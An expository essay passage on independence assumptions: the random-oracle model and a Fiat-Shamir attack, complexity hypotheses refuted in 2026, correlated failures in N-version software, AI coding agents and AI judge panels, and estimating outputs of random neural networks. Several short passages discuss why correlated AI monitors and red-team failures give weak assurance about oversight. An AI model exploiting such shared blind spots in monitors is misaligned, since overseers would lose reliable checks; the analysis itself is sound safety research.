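The three disagreed about what follows and published separate conclusions. Ran Canetti considered the random-oracle model a bad abstraction, partly because somebody might break the real protocol without solving the hard problem its proof relies on. Oded Goldreich would use the model only as a sanity check. He would reject a scheme that fails even with an ideal hash function, but he would not treat passing as evidence that the real scheme is secure. Shai Halevi preferred standards that have a proof in the model to standards that don't, because the proof excludes a broad class of attacks. He suspected that the published schemes share some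 unidentified feature that makes the heuristic work for them, and he wanted to see less artificial examples of failure.

### A proof system that accepts false statements

Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov provided one in their 2025 paper *How to Prove False Statements*, which attacks a standard proof system used in practice. Such systems let a prover convince a verifier that a program gives a certain output, without the verifier running the program.

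Many proof systems turn the claim into an equation between two polynomials, which the verifier checks at one random point. If the claim is false, the polynomials differ, and two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points. With q points to choose from, a false claim passes with probability at most d/q. For d = 1,000,000 and q = 2^128, this bound is about 3 × 10^−33.

Designers remove the interaction between prover and verifier with a transformation that Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir introduced in 1986. The prover hashes the messages so far and uses the result in place of the random point the verifier would have chosen. If the hash function were a random oracle, the prover could not arrange for a false claim to hold at that point.

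Khovratovich and colleagues wrote a program that computes the hash function. The program calculates which point the verifier will check and adjusts its own result so that the polynomials agree there, although they differ elsewhere. The verifier will then accept a proof of a false statement about this program. The attack works for every hash function. They can also rewrite any program so that it behaves exactly as before, but the verifier accepts a proof that it gives whatever output they choose.

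Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, considers the setting still highly contrived and does not expect the result to lead to practical attacks. Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, work on a version of Fiat-Shamir meant to stay secure with a concrete hash function.

Both failures have the same cause: someone chose the computation with the hash function in view. The random-oracle model presumes that the hash function's outputs are unrelated to everything else in the system. This is reasonable if people wrote the rest of the system for some other purpose, but wrong if they put the code of the hash function inside it. Statistical tests of the outputs cannot detect this, because the outputs may look perfectly random on every ordinary input. Testing the rewritten program doesn't help either, since it behaves exactly like the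 original. Only someone who reads its code can find the problem. (The same condition applies when the Alignment Research Center proposes treating the output of a circuit that computes a hash function as random.)

### Why hardness rests on failed searches

A proof in the random-oracle model usually needs a second assumption, such as that nobody can invert f without the key. Nobody has proved this for any function in use. Cryptographers believe it mainly because many capable people have looked for a fast way to invert these functions and failed.

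One could try to argue for hardness from a random model instead. There are 2^(2^n) functions that assign a yes or no to every string of n bits, and far fewer small circuits. So nearly all of these functions need a circuit of about 2^n/n gates, which is roughly 10^28 gates for n = 100. A problem that resembled a random function would therefore be extremely hard.

But this argument would make easy problems hard too. In 3-SAT, the input is a list of conditions on n yes/no variables. Each condition mentions three variables and can be satisfied in several ways, and the task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies them all. The version with two variables per condition, 2-SAT, can be solved quickly even for millions of variables. Aaronson's *Reasons to believe* notes that a proof that 3-SAT is hard has to depend on how it differs from 2-SAT. It would also have to show that such problems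 are hard because they don't look like random functions. Complexity theorists therefore have nothing like Cramér's model for predicting which problems are hard. They usually pick a well-studied problem, assume that the known methods for solving it are nearly the best possible, and derive the hardness of other problems from that.

### What fell in 2026

Several of these assumptions failed within a few months.

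| | What people believed | What is now known |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT with n variables | time at least 2^(cn) for some c > 0 | less than 2^(cn) for every c > 0, once n is large enough |
| 3SUM on n numbers | time about n² | n^1.9992 or less |
| All-pairs shortest paths, n places | time about n³ | n^2.9995 or less |
| Multiplying two n-by-n matrices | about n² operations (hoped for) | about n^2.25, and no fewer |
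| HAWK signatures | full key strength | about half |

Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, where trying every assignment to n variables takes 2^n steps. Uwe Schöning's algorithm, published the same year, takes about 2^(0.415n), and twenty years of further work brought this down only to about 2^(0.386n). It seemed reasonable to suppose, as the hypothesis does, that the coefficient of n could not be brought all the way to zero.

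In October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm for which it does. Lance Fortnow gives the running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026): apart from factors that matter little, it is 2 to the power of a constant times

n · log log n / √(log n).

The fraction multiplying n shrinks to zero, but very slowly. The algorithm works for conditions with any fixed number of variables, so it also refutes a stronger version of the hypothesis, which said that the time gets arbitrarily close to 2^n as the conditions get longer. OpenAI's proof came with a Lean version. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, also formalized in Lean. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs.

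Nobody will notice the difference when solving an actual problem. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's paper that its algorithm tries all the possibilities unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (the individual conditions), a number with more than 39,000 digits. Like the belief about primes in short intervals that Maier's theorem disproved, this belief was false, but no feasible computation would have exposed it.

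The speedups for 3SUM and shortest paths are also tiny. In 3SUM, the task is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. In the shortest-paths problem, the task is to find the shortest route between every two of n places. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the faster algorithms, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) simplified and strengthened them in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. For 3SUM with a billion numbers, going from n² to n^1.9992 saves less than 2% of the work, even if the new algorithm has no extra overhead. It saves half only when n reaches about 10^376.

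The hypotheses ruled out any saving of this kind, so its exact size hardly matters for the theory. Computer scientists had shown that 3SUM and shortest paths can both be rewritten as a problem about finding triangles in networks. Many considered this problem one of the most reliably hard in the field, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams remark that "the evidence seemed good". Researchers had even proved that no algorithm of certain restricted types could do better. The new method falls outside those types because it uses matrix multiplication.

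The triangle problem needs relatively few entries of a matrix product, and people had thought matrix multiplication was useful only when one wants all of them. The new algorithm takes a multiplication method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and skips the steps that contribute only to unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with better-known multiplication formulas, without success. The one that worked relies on an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981.

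Other methods followed the first. In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gave a different fast algorithm for 3SUM and extended it to the problem of deciding whether any k of n numbers add up to zero, for every odd k.

The best known upper bound on the exponent of matrix multiplication had fallen from 3 to below 2.372 since 1969, and many researchers expected it to reach 2 because nobody knew of any obstacle. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI proved in November that the exponent is exactly 9/4. For matrices with 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, this exponent gives about a third as many operations as the old bound allowed, but ten times as many as an exponent of 2 would have given.

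Researchers had missed a faster algorithm for 3SUM and a barrier for matrix multiplication. Someone who had learned from 3SUM to always expect faster algorithms would have been wrong about matrix multiplication.

HAWK, the case with the clearest practical meaning, was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. It had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. For a scheme meant to take 2^128 steps to break, halving the strength leaves 2^64 steps, about 18 billion billion times fewer. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Nobody had yet deployed it, so the review process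 caught the weakness in time, but only because the search now included an AI model.

### What does not follow

When a hypothesis turns out to be false, its consequences lose that support but may still be true. For instance, the stronger version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis implied that one cannot find two perpendicular vectors in a large collection much faster than by comparing all the pairs. Computational Complexity notes that the failure of the two hypotheses doesn't refute what people had derived from them.

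P versus NP also remains open. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n^10. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. If 3-SAT were in P, every problem in NP would be too, but the new algorithm is still far slower than any fixed power of n.

The new algorithm also does not speed up most other problems in NP. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest tour through n cities, and the best known method takes about 2^n steps. A natural way to rewrite it as a 3-SAT problem uses a variable for each combination of a city and a place in the tour, or n² variables. To beat 2^n steps, the new algorithm would have to divide the exponent n² by more than n, but it divides it by less than √(log n²).

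It is less clear how far the events of 2026 should reduce confidence that P and NP differ. In *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity* (2012), Barak warned against "too much skepticism" about such questions and cited Aaronson's view that other sciences would by now have declared P ≠ NP a law of nature. When Ryan Williams put the probability that P = NP at 20%, Fortnow replied on the Computational Complexity blog (2018) that this was "nearly 20% too high", partly because nobody had found a non-trivial algorithm for general NP problems.

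That reason is now slightly weaker. Bernardo Subercaseaux observed that the new algorithm gives a small saving for any computation that involves guessing, at least on a standard type of idealised computer. But P = NP would require reducing exponential time to polynomial time, and nothing found in 2026 comes close. It seems reasonable to become much less sure of hypotheses that exclude even tiny improvements, and only a little less sure that P and NP differ.

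### Failed searches and clean tests

How much a failed search tells us depends on how likely it was to succeed. Suppose that before the search we give probability p to the existence of a faster algorithm (or an attack on a signature scheme). If one exists, the search finds it with probability q. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that one exists is

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq).

If p = 1/2, a search with q = 0.9 lowers the probability to 9%, while one with q = 0.2 lowers it only to 44%.

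For a safety test on randomly drawn inputs, we can calculate the equivalent of q for any given failure rate, which is how the rule of three works. We cannot do this for a search by researchers, because they do not draw algorithms at random, and a hundred people who all think matrix multiplication is useless for a problem are not making a hundred independent attempts. The same is true of a red team, a group that tries to provoke an AI model into harmful behaviour by whatever methods its members can think of. If a red team finds nothing, its report is the same kind of evidence as HAWK's two years of review.

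New searchers can also show that q was lower than people assumed. The algorithm for 3SUM used ideas from the early 1980s, so people could have found it decades ago. An AI model found it instead, which is a reason to trust other failed searches less if they ended before such models took part. Likewise, a red team's failure to find problems is little evidence of what better-equipped attackers would find a year later.

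The evidence for the random-oracle heuristic also comes partly from failed searches. Its record in practice is good because nobody has found an attack, and Halevi noted that this record becomes more convincing the longer that remains true. But the heuristic is also based on a model, in which the estimate holds only if the rest of the system is unrelated to the hash function. A designer can look for a violation by asking who chose the computation and whether that computation can evaluate the hash function. In September 2026, someone relying on the hardness of 3SUM could have checked only whether anybody had published a faster algorithm.

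## Software versions assumed to fail independently

In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming as a way to get very reliable software out of less reliable programs. Several teams separately write a program from the same specification. All the versions run side by side on the same inputs, and the system acts on the majority's answer. The method relies on the heuristic argument that teams working separately should make unrelated mistakes, so one can multiply the versions' failure rates to estimate how often they fail together.

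Suppose three versions each fail on a random input with probability p. The vote goes wrong only if at least two of them fail together. If the failures are independent, this has probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p²,

which is 3 × 10^−12 for p = 10^−6.

### Why multiplying is tempting

Critical flight software may have to fail less than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Butler and Finelli calculate that running one copy of such a system until its first failure would take more than a million years on average. With 10,000 copies, it would still take 114 years. Fixing bugs as they turn up would also take too long. For one program, they extrapolated the trend in earlier bugs and found that 23 would have to be fixed before the failure rate was low enough, and that the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear.

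Testing a single version to a failure rate of 10^−6 is easy by comparison. By the rule of three, it takes about three million runs without a failure, or five weeks at one run per second. If the versions fail independently, the voting system then has a failure rate of 3 × 10^−12 per run, or about one failure in 100 million hours. Without that assumption, the same test results are consistent with anything from no failures at all to about one every hundred hours.

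Testing the versions together can refute the assumption that they fail independently, but can't confirm it when failures are very rare. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, joint failures could be a thousand times more common than independence predicts, and a century of testing would probably still show none.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson refuted the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, for programs that fail often enough to study. By then, the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings.

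Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that uses radar echoes to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, which differed between programs so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and counted any difference from the output of a heavily tested reference program as a failure.

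The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average was about 700 failures in a million inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that there would have been 127 such inputs if failures were independent. The gap is far wider for larger groups. Under independence, the published failure counts imply that three or more versions should have failed together on fewer than one input in the million, but they did so on 704. On two inputs, eight versions failed.

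About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds. Others, checking whether three points lie on a line, tested for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot 180. This omission made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version also failed on all 37 of those inputs. The students had evidently not copied from each other, since programs from both universities shared the same faults.

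Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the programmers were students working without a common development process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. In a UCLA experiment with a stricter process, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

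Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) points out that the students had tested their own programs before the 200-case screening, and that these programs failed less often than any for which the critics had published failure rates. The UCLA experiment used six versions and 1,000 inputs, and its published reports contained no test of independence. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms, which left the versions less room to differ. Counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led experiment with 20 versions from four universities had also rejected independence, and one of the critics was among its researchers.

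The critics could still be right that a better process would reduce the overlap in failures, since nobody had compared development methods in a controlled experiment. Knight and Leveson claimed only that the versions written for their particular problem did not fail independently, and they didn't say that voting was useless. A vote among three of their versions failed on about 40 inputs in a million, and a single version failed nearly 20 times as often. If the versions had failed independently, voting would have reduced the failure rate by a factor of more than 600.

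### Some inputs are harder than others

Eckhardt and Lee had published an explanation before the experiment appeared, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). They imagine all the programmers who might write a version, and let θ(x) be the proportion whose program would fail on input x. The average of θ over all inputs is p, the failure rate of a typical version.

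Now pick two programmers at random, with no contact between them. On any one input x, both of their programs fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ),

where Var(θ), the variance, measures how much difficulty differs from input to input. Multiplying the two failure rates gives only p². This is correct only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

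Suppose each version fails on 1 input in 1,000, but all the failures fall within the hardest 1% of inputs, where a version fails 1 time in 10. Two versions then fail together with probability

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the overall rates gives 1 in a million. A vote among three versions fails about once in 3,600 inputs, although the independence formula predicts once in 330,000.

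The presumption of independence works within the hard inputs here but not for average failure rates. An estimator with information about which inputs are hard could correct the mistake. The correction can be large even when the failure rate is low. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, each version fails on only 2 in 10,000 inputs, and reaching a failure rate of 10^−9 takes 17 versions instead of the 5 that independence predicts. If more than half of all programmers would get a particular input wrong, adding versions makes the majority vote on that input more likely to be wrong.

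Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later argued that deliberately different development methods could help. If two methods have difficulty functions θ_A and θ_B, the covariance of these functions replaces the variance in the formula. This covariance is small or even negative when different inputs are hard for the two methods.

### The experiment repeated with AI programmers

Language models from different companies might seem to provide such different methods, and they have made extra versions cheap to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

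| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 27 | 48 |
| Average failures of one version | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs where two or more should fail, if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Inputs where two or more did fail | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures of a three-version vote, if independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |
| Average failures of a three-version vote | about 40 | 131 |

The AI versions failed less often than the students' programs, but voting helped them less. Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. The program has to find the smallest circle that contains three points, and many versions used the circle that passes through all three, which is larger than necessary when the points form an obtuse triangle. Programs from different companies, in different languages, often failed on exactly the same inputs.

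Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 ways to choose three versions, and 68% of the trios never failed. They conclude that voting is worthwhile, which seems right for average reliability. One version had failed 10,469 times, while no trio failed more than 419 times. But their figures imply that the trios that did fail averaged 416 failures each, so voting removed the mistakes found in only one version and had almost no effect on the mistake that versions shared. Estimating the voting system's failure rate by multiplying the versions' failure rates would have given an answer wrong by a factor of about 400.

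That result came from a single programming problem. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain. Varying the prompt made almost no difference.

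Programs also shared more failures on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size. Nogueira and colleagues report that the overlap on edge-case tests was 3.4 standard deviations above the level expected if programs failed independently, compared with 2.0 on ordinary tests. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation, but much of the increase arises because there were about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones. Converted to correlation coefficients, the overlaps are roughly 0.77 for edge cases and 0.68 for ordinary tests.

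### The same wrong answer

Models share mistakes outside programming too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On a set with mostly ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. A model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had announced no connection.

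Some of this agreement arises because models in general tend to pick certain wrong options. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, use other models' answers to estimate how likely each option is to be picked, then subtract the agreement this would produce. The remaining agreement, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (the maximum), averages 0.17 for the fifth of model pairs with the most similar writing patterns and 0.09 for the fifth with the least similar.

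The evidence is mixed on whether better models share more mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more mistakes, even when from different companies, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. But when the answer key is wrong, accurate models will give the same correct answer and be marked wrong together, which looks like a shared mistake. In Nogueira and colleagues' programming tests, the stronger models overlapped less with other models than the weaker ones did.

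### Counting AI judges

Developers often ask several models to judge an answer and treat their agreement as strong evidence. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation ρ, the panel is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kaur's correction for similar benchmark prompts has the same form. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five.

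Other panels did worse. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5 independent judges. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, which made the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is usually 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from other studies that used different questions.

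A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single voter. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weak models can outvote a strong one even if their errors are independent, but in this test the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

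Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of examples with trusted answers. This works for common errors, but showing that two AI monitors together miss only one harmful output in a million would require testing them on about three million outputs already known to be harmful.

### Independence of evidence

The UK AI Security Institute includes the general problem in the research agenda of the Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million. The part headed "Independence of Evidence" is about an AI system that supports a claim with many pieces of evidence that people must combine. If the pieces look independent but come from the same faulty source, people will trust the claim too much.

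Some proposed methods for supervising advanced AI need independent evidence. In prover-estimator debate, one AI system argues for a claim by breaking it into smaller ones, and another estimates how likely each is to be true. The proof that this leads to correct answers assumes that claims have several independent pieces of evidence behind them. Adding human judges doesn't guarantee independence, because people have similar biases that persist over time.

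The agenda's questions include how to recognise independent evidence in practice, in fields such as engineering and mathematics, and whether a weaker condition would be enough for the proofs. Another is whether the supervision methods could be used to test for independence. An AI debate over whether two pieces of evidence share a source would still need judges who don't share a bias about the answer.

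## Estimating the outputs of random neural networks

Separately written programs and AI judges share mistakes because their makers had something in common, but the weights of an untrained neural network come from a random number generator and have no such common cause. The Alignment Research Center has used this to estimate the average output of untrained networks without running them. For wide networks, its estimates are more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation, which is the clearest success of heuristic estimation on neural networks so far.

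### The task

A multilayer perceptron is one of the simplest neural networks. It passes a list of n numbers through a series of layers with n units each. Every unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. If the matrix W₁ holds the weights of the first layer, W₂ those of the second and so on, a network with L hidden layers computes

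M(x) = W_(L+1) ReLU(W_L … ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x)) …).

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) aim to estimate the average of each of a network's outputs over all inputs, given its weights. They draw each weight independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and the inputs are independent standard normal numbers.

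The answer averages to zero over all random networks, because the weights in the last layer are as likely to be negative as positive. Much of the earlier theory of wide networks concerns such averages. Wu and colleagues want the answer for one particular network, which depends on that network's weights.

Sampling can also estimate the network's average output. The average over N random inputs has a mean squared error of about 1/N, in units of the variance of a single output, so reaching a mean squared error of ε² takes about 1/ε² runs. Each run of a network of width n takes about n² multiplications per layer, so for a fixed number of layers the total number of multiplications is proportional to n²/ε².

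### Carrying means and covariances forward

The alternative is to describe the distribution of values in each layer and use the weights to work out the distribution in the next. Christiano and colleagues proposed this in 2022. Versions of this method differ in how much information about the distribution they carry from layer to layer.

The crudest version tracks only the mean of each unit, as if every input equaled the average input. Here the average input is zero and ReLU(0) = 0, so this version estimates zero everywhere.

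Mean propagation, as Wu and colleagues define it, also tracks the average variance of the units in a layer. It calculates the variance of a weighted sum in the next layer by adding the variances of the terms, which is correct only if the units are uncorrelated. It then treats the sum as normally distributed, which is nearly true of a sum of many unrelated terms, and calculates the mean and variance after the ReLU.

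Covariance propagation drops the assumption that pairs of units are uncorrelated. It carries the covariance of every pair in a matrix Σ, which a layer of weights W turns into WΣWᵀ. After the ReLU, the covariance of units i and j is approximately

Σ_ij · c_i · c_j,

where c_i is the probability that unit i has a positive sum. This version still treats the sums in a layer as jointly normal, which means that it allows no relation among three or more units beyond what their pairs imply.

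Such relations do occur. Let X and Y be fair coin tosses with values +1 and −1, and let Z = XY. Any two of the three are independent, so all the covariances are zero, yet the product XYZ is always 1. The quantities that measure relations of this kind are cumulants. The first cumulant of a variable is its mean, and the second cumulant of two variables is their covariance. The third is

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[(X − E[X])(Y − E[Y])(Z − E[Z])],

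which equals 1 for the coins. The fourth cumulant takes the average product of four deviations and subtracts what the pairs account for:

κ(X₁, X₂, X₃, X₄) = E[D₁D₂D₃D₄] − κ₁₂κ₃₄ − κ₁₃κ₂₄ − κ₁₄κ₂₃,

where D_i = X_i − E[X_i] and κ_ij is the covariance of X_i and X_j. Higher cumulants continue the pattern. A cumulant is zero whenever its variables split into two groups that are independent of each other. Setting every cumulant above order K to zero is therefore a presumption of independence, and raising K by one weakens it. Wu and colleagues use values of K from 1 (mean propagation) to 4.

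### A network with three units

Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be independent standard normal inputs. Two units receive z₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and z₂ = (x₁ + x₃)/√2. The shared input gives these sums a correlation of 1/2. The units output h₁ = ReLU(z₁) and h₂ = ReLU(z₂), and a third unit outputs

y = ReLU(h₁ − h₂).

What is the average of y?

Both h₁ and h₂ have mean 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 and variance 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341, so h₁ − h₂ has mean 0. If this difference were normal with standard deviation σ, the average of y would be 0.399σ.

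Using only the means gives an estimate of 0. If h₁ and h₂ were uncorrelated, the variance of their difference would be 0.341 + 0.341 = 0.682, so σ would be 0.826 and the estimate would be 0.329. Their covariance is 0.145, which lowers the variance to 0.682 − 2 × 0.145, or 0.391, and the estimate to 0.249.

Swapping the two units reverses the sign of h₁ − h₂ but leaves its distribution unchanged, so its third cumulant is zero. The fourth cumulant is 0.301, and the standard correction for it subtracts 0.399 × 0.301/(24σ³) ≈ 0.020 from the estimate. The exact answer is 1/(2√(2π)) ≈ 0.199.

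| What the estimate uses | Estimated average of y | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Means only | 0 | −0.199 |
| Means and variances | 0.329 | +0.130 |
| Covariance as well | 0.249 | +0.050 |
| Third cumulant as well | 0.249 | +0.050 |
| Fourth cumulant as well | 0.229 | +0.030 |
| Exact answer | 0.199 | 0 |

Sampling is clearly better for a network this small. About 60 random inputs would typically match the covariance estimate, and about 180 would match the last one.

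If the third unit instead receives 100 independent copies of the pair, each scaled down by a factor of 10, the variance of the sum is still 0.391, but its fourth cumulant is 100 times smaller. The covariance estimate is off by about 0.0002, and sampling would need roughly three million inputs to be as accurate. The method works best on wide networks because the more unrelated terms a unit adds up, the closer their sum is to normal.

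The example uses the exact covariance of h₁ and h₂. The approximate formula Σ_ij · c_i · c_j gives 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.125 instead of 0.145. In a wide random network the difference is small, because two different units typically have a correlation of order 1/√n and the omitted terms contain higher powers of it. But for the variance of a single unit, the same formula would give 0.25 instead of 0.341 at any width, because a unit's correlation with itself is always 1. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate variances separately, and treat higher cumulants in which a unit appears more than once similarly. When they removed this adjustment and a related one, making the network wider no longer reduced the error.

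### How much cheaper than sampling

For a fixed number of layers, the mean squared error of the version that tracks cumulants up to order K shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K. The higher orders take a lot of computation, since a layer of 256 units has about 17 million third cumulants. Wu and colleagues found a compressed way to store them that reduces the running time by a factor of n.

With this they prove that reaching a mean squared error of ε² takes on the order of n/ε² operations, compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof covers a fixed number of layers as the width grows, an ε² no larger than about 1/n², and polynomial activation functions, which exclude ReLU. The error bound is an average over random networks, so it doesn't rule out large errors on a few of them.

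In experiments, the method also works for ReLU. Wu and colleagues tested networks of width 256, using about 17 billion random inputs to find the true averages. The best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers, and usually between 10 and 100 times as efficient with four. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that some of the four-layer estimates matched sampling with less than one hundredth of the computation. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a standard improvement that spreads the sample inputs more evenly than chance would, made sampling at most about 10 times better.

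### Rare events

The result most relevant to safety is about estimating low probabilities. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. They gave the third-cumulant method about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs. For probabilities below about one in 5,700, sampling with that much computation is worse than always answering zero. The third-cumulant method had a relative error under 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000, which is 100 times smaller.

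A short calculation shows why the third cumulant matters so much here. Suppose a sum has mean 0, variance 1 and third cumulant 0.1. The normal approximation gives it a 0.00135 chance of exceeding 3. The standard correction for the third cumulant adds

(0.1/6) · (3² − 1) · φ(3) ≈ 0.0006,

where φ is the normal density, and this raises the probability by 44%. The same third cumulant has no effect on the corresponding estimate of the average ReLU output. A small departure from normality can thus be invisible in an average and still raise the estimated risk of an extreme value by almost half.

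The method lost its advantage at probabilities of around one in 50 million, where it was no better than answering "zero". That is the least acceptable error for a dangerous event. A claim of less than one failure in a billion would be well outside the method's range on this budget.

### Where the method loses to sampling

The main limit is the number of layers, because each layer adds some error and passes it on to the next. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error grows like (L/n)^K, and their tests on deeper networks roughly agree. The error of sampling does not grow with depth, and at width 256 with eight hidden layers, the fourth-order version already did worse than sampling.

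The method is also slower in practice than its operation counts suggest. It often takes longer to run than sampling, though it is still faster on networks with two hidden layers. Wu and colleagues attribute this mostly to unoptimised code and expect further optimisation to fix it. They don't know how to match sampling on narrow networks, or on networks whose depth grows with their width.

The most important limit is that the weights must be random. In a small test, Wu and colleagues trained a network by minimising their estimate of its error. This worked slightly less well than ordinary training, possibly because the weights stopped being random during training.

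### What outside entrants achieved

At the end of May 2026, the Alignment Research Center invited anyone to improve on its algorithms, with prizes that eventually came to $150,000. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the center allowed any method, including sampling, but "strongly" expected the best possible ones to avoid sampling entirely. AIcrowd, which hosts such contests, gave every entry the same limit on arithmetic operations per network and scored it on its squared error for the last layer, with a bonus for using fewer operations.

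The first full round used networks of width 256 with 32 layers. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in that round tended to be variations of sampling. The write-up *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes how one entrant began with covariance propagation and ended with a refined sampler that scored 23 times better.

One entry combines deduction with extrapolation from tested inputs. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, skye_nygaard (2026) ran the same fixed set of inputs through every network and scored about four times better than the sampling reference. These inputs form a 5-design, which means that averaging over them gives the exact average over the sphere for any polynomial of degree up to 5. The estimate is therefore a deduction for such polynomials, but for a ReLU network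 it also relies on the unseen inputs behaving like the chosen ones.

The organisers made the second round's networks wider and shallower, with 1,024 units in each of 16 layers, to give cumulant methods a better chance. This reduced the ratio of depth to width, L/n, from 1/8 to 1/64. The conjectured error of a Kth-order method is (L/n)^K, so for third-order methods it fell by a factor of 8³ = 512.

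In the second round, cumulant methods won easily. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, an entrant ranked around tenth in September, reports a third-cumulant method that scored about 200 times better than sampling. Its squared error was about 185 times smaller than that of the centre's own covariance propagation. The original third-cumulant algorithm would have used 3.7 times the allowed budget, so much of the work went into making it more efficient. Anthropic's Claude wrote all the code under 504aldo's direction.

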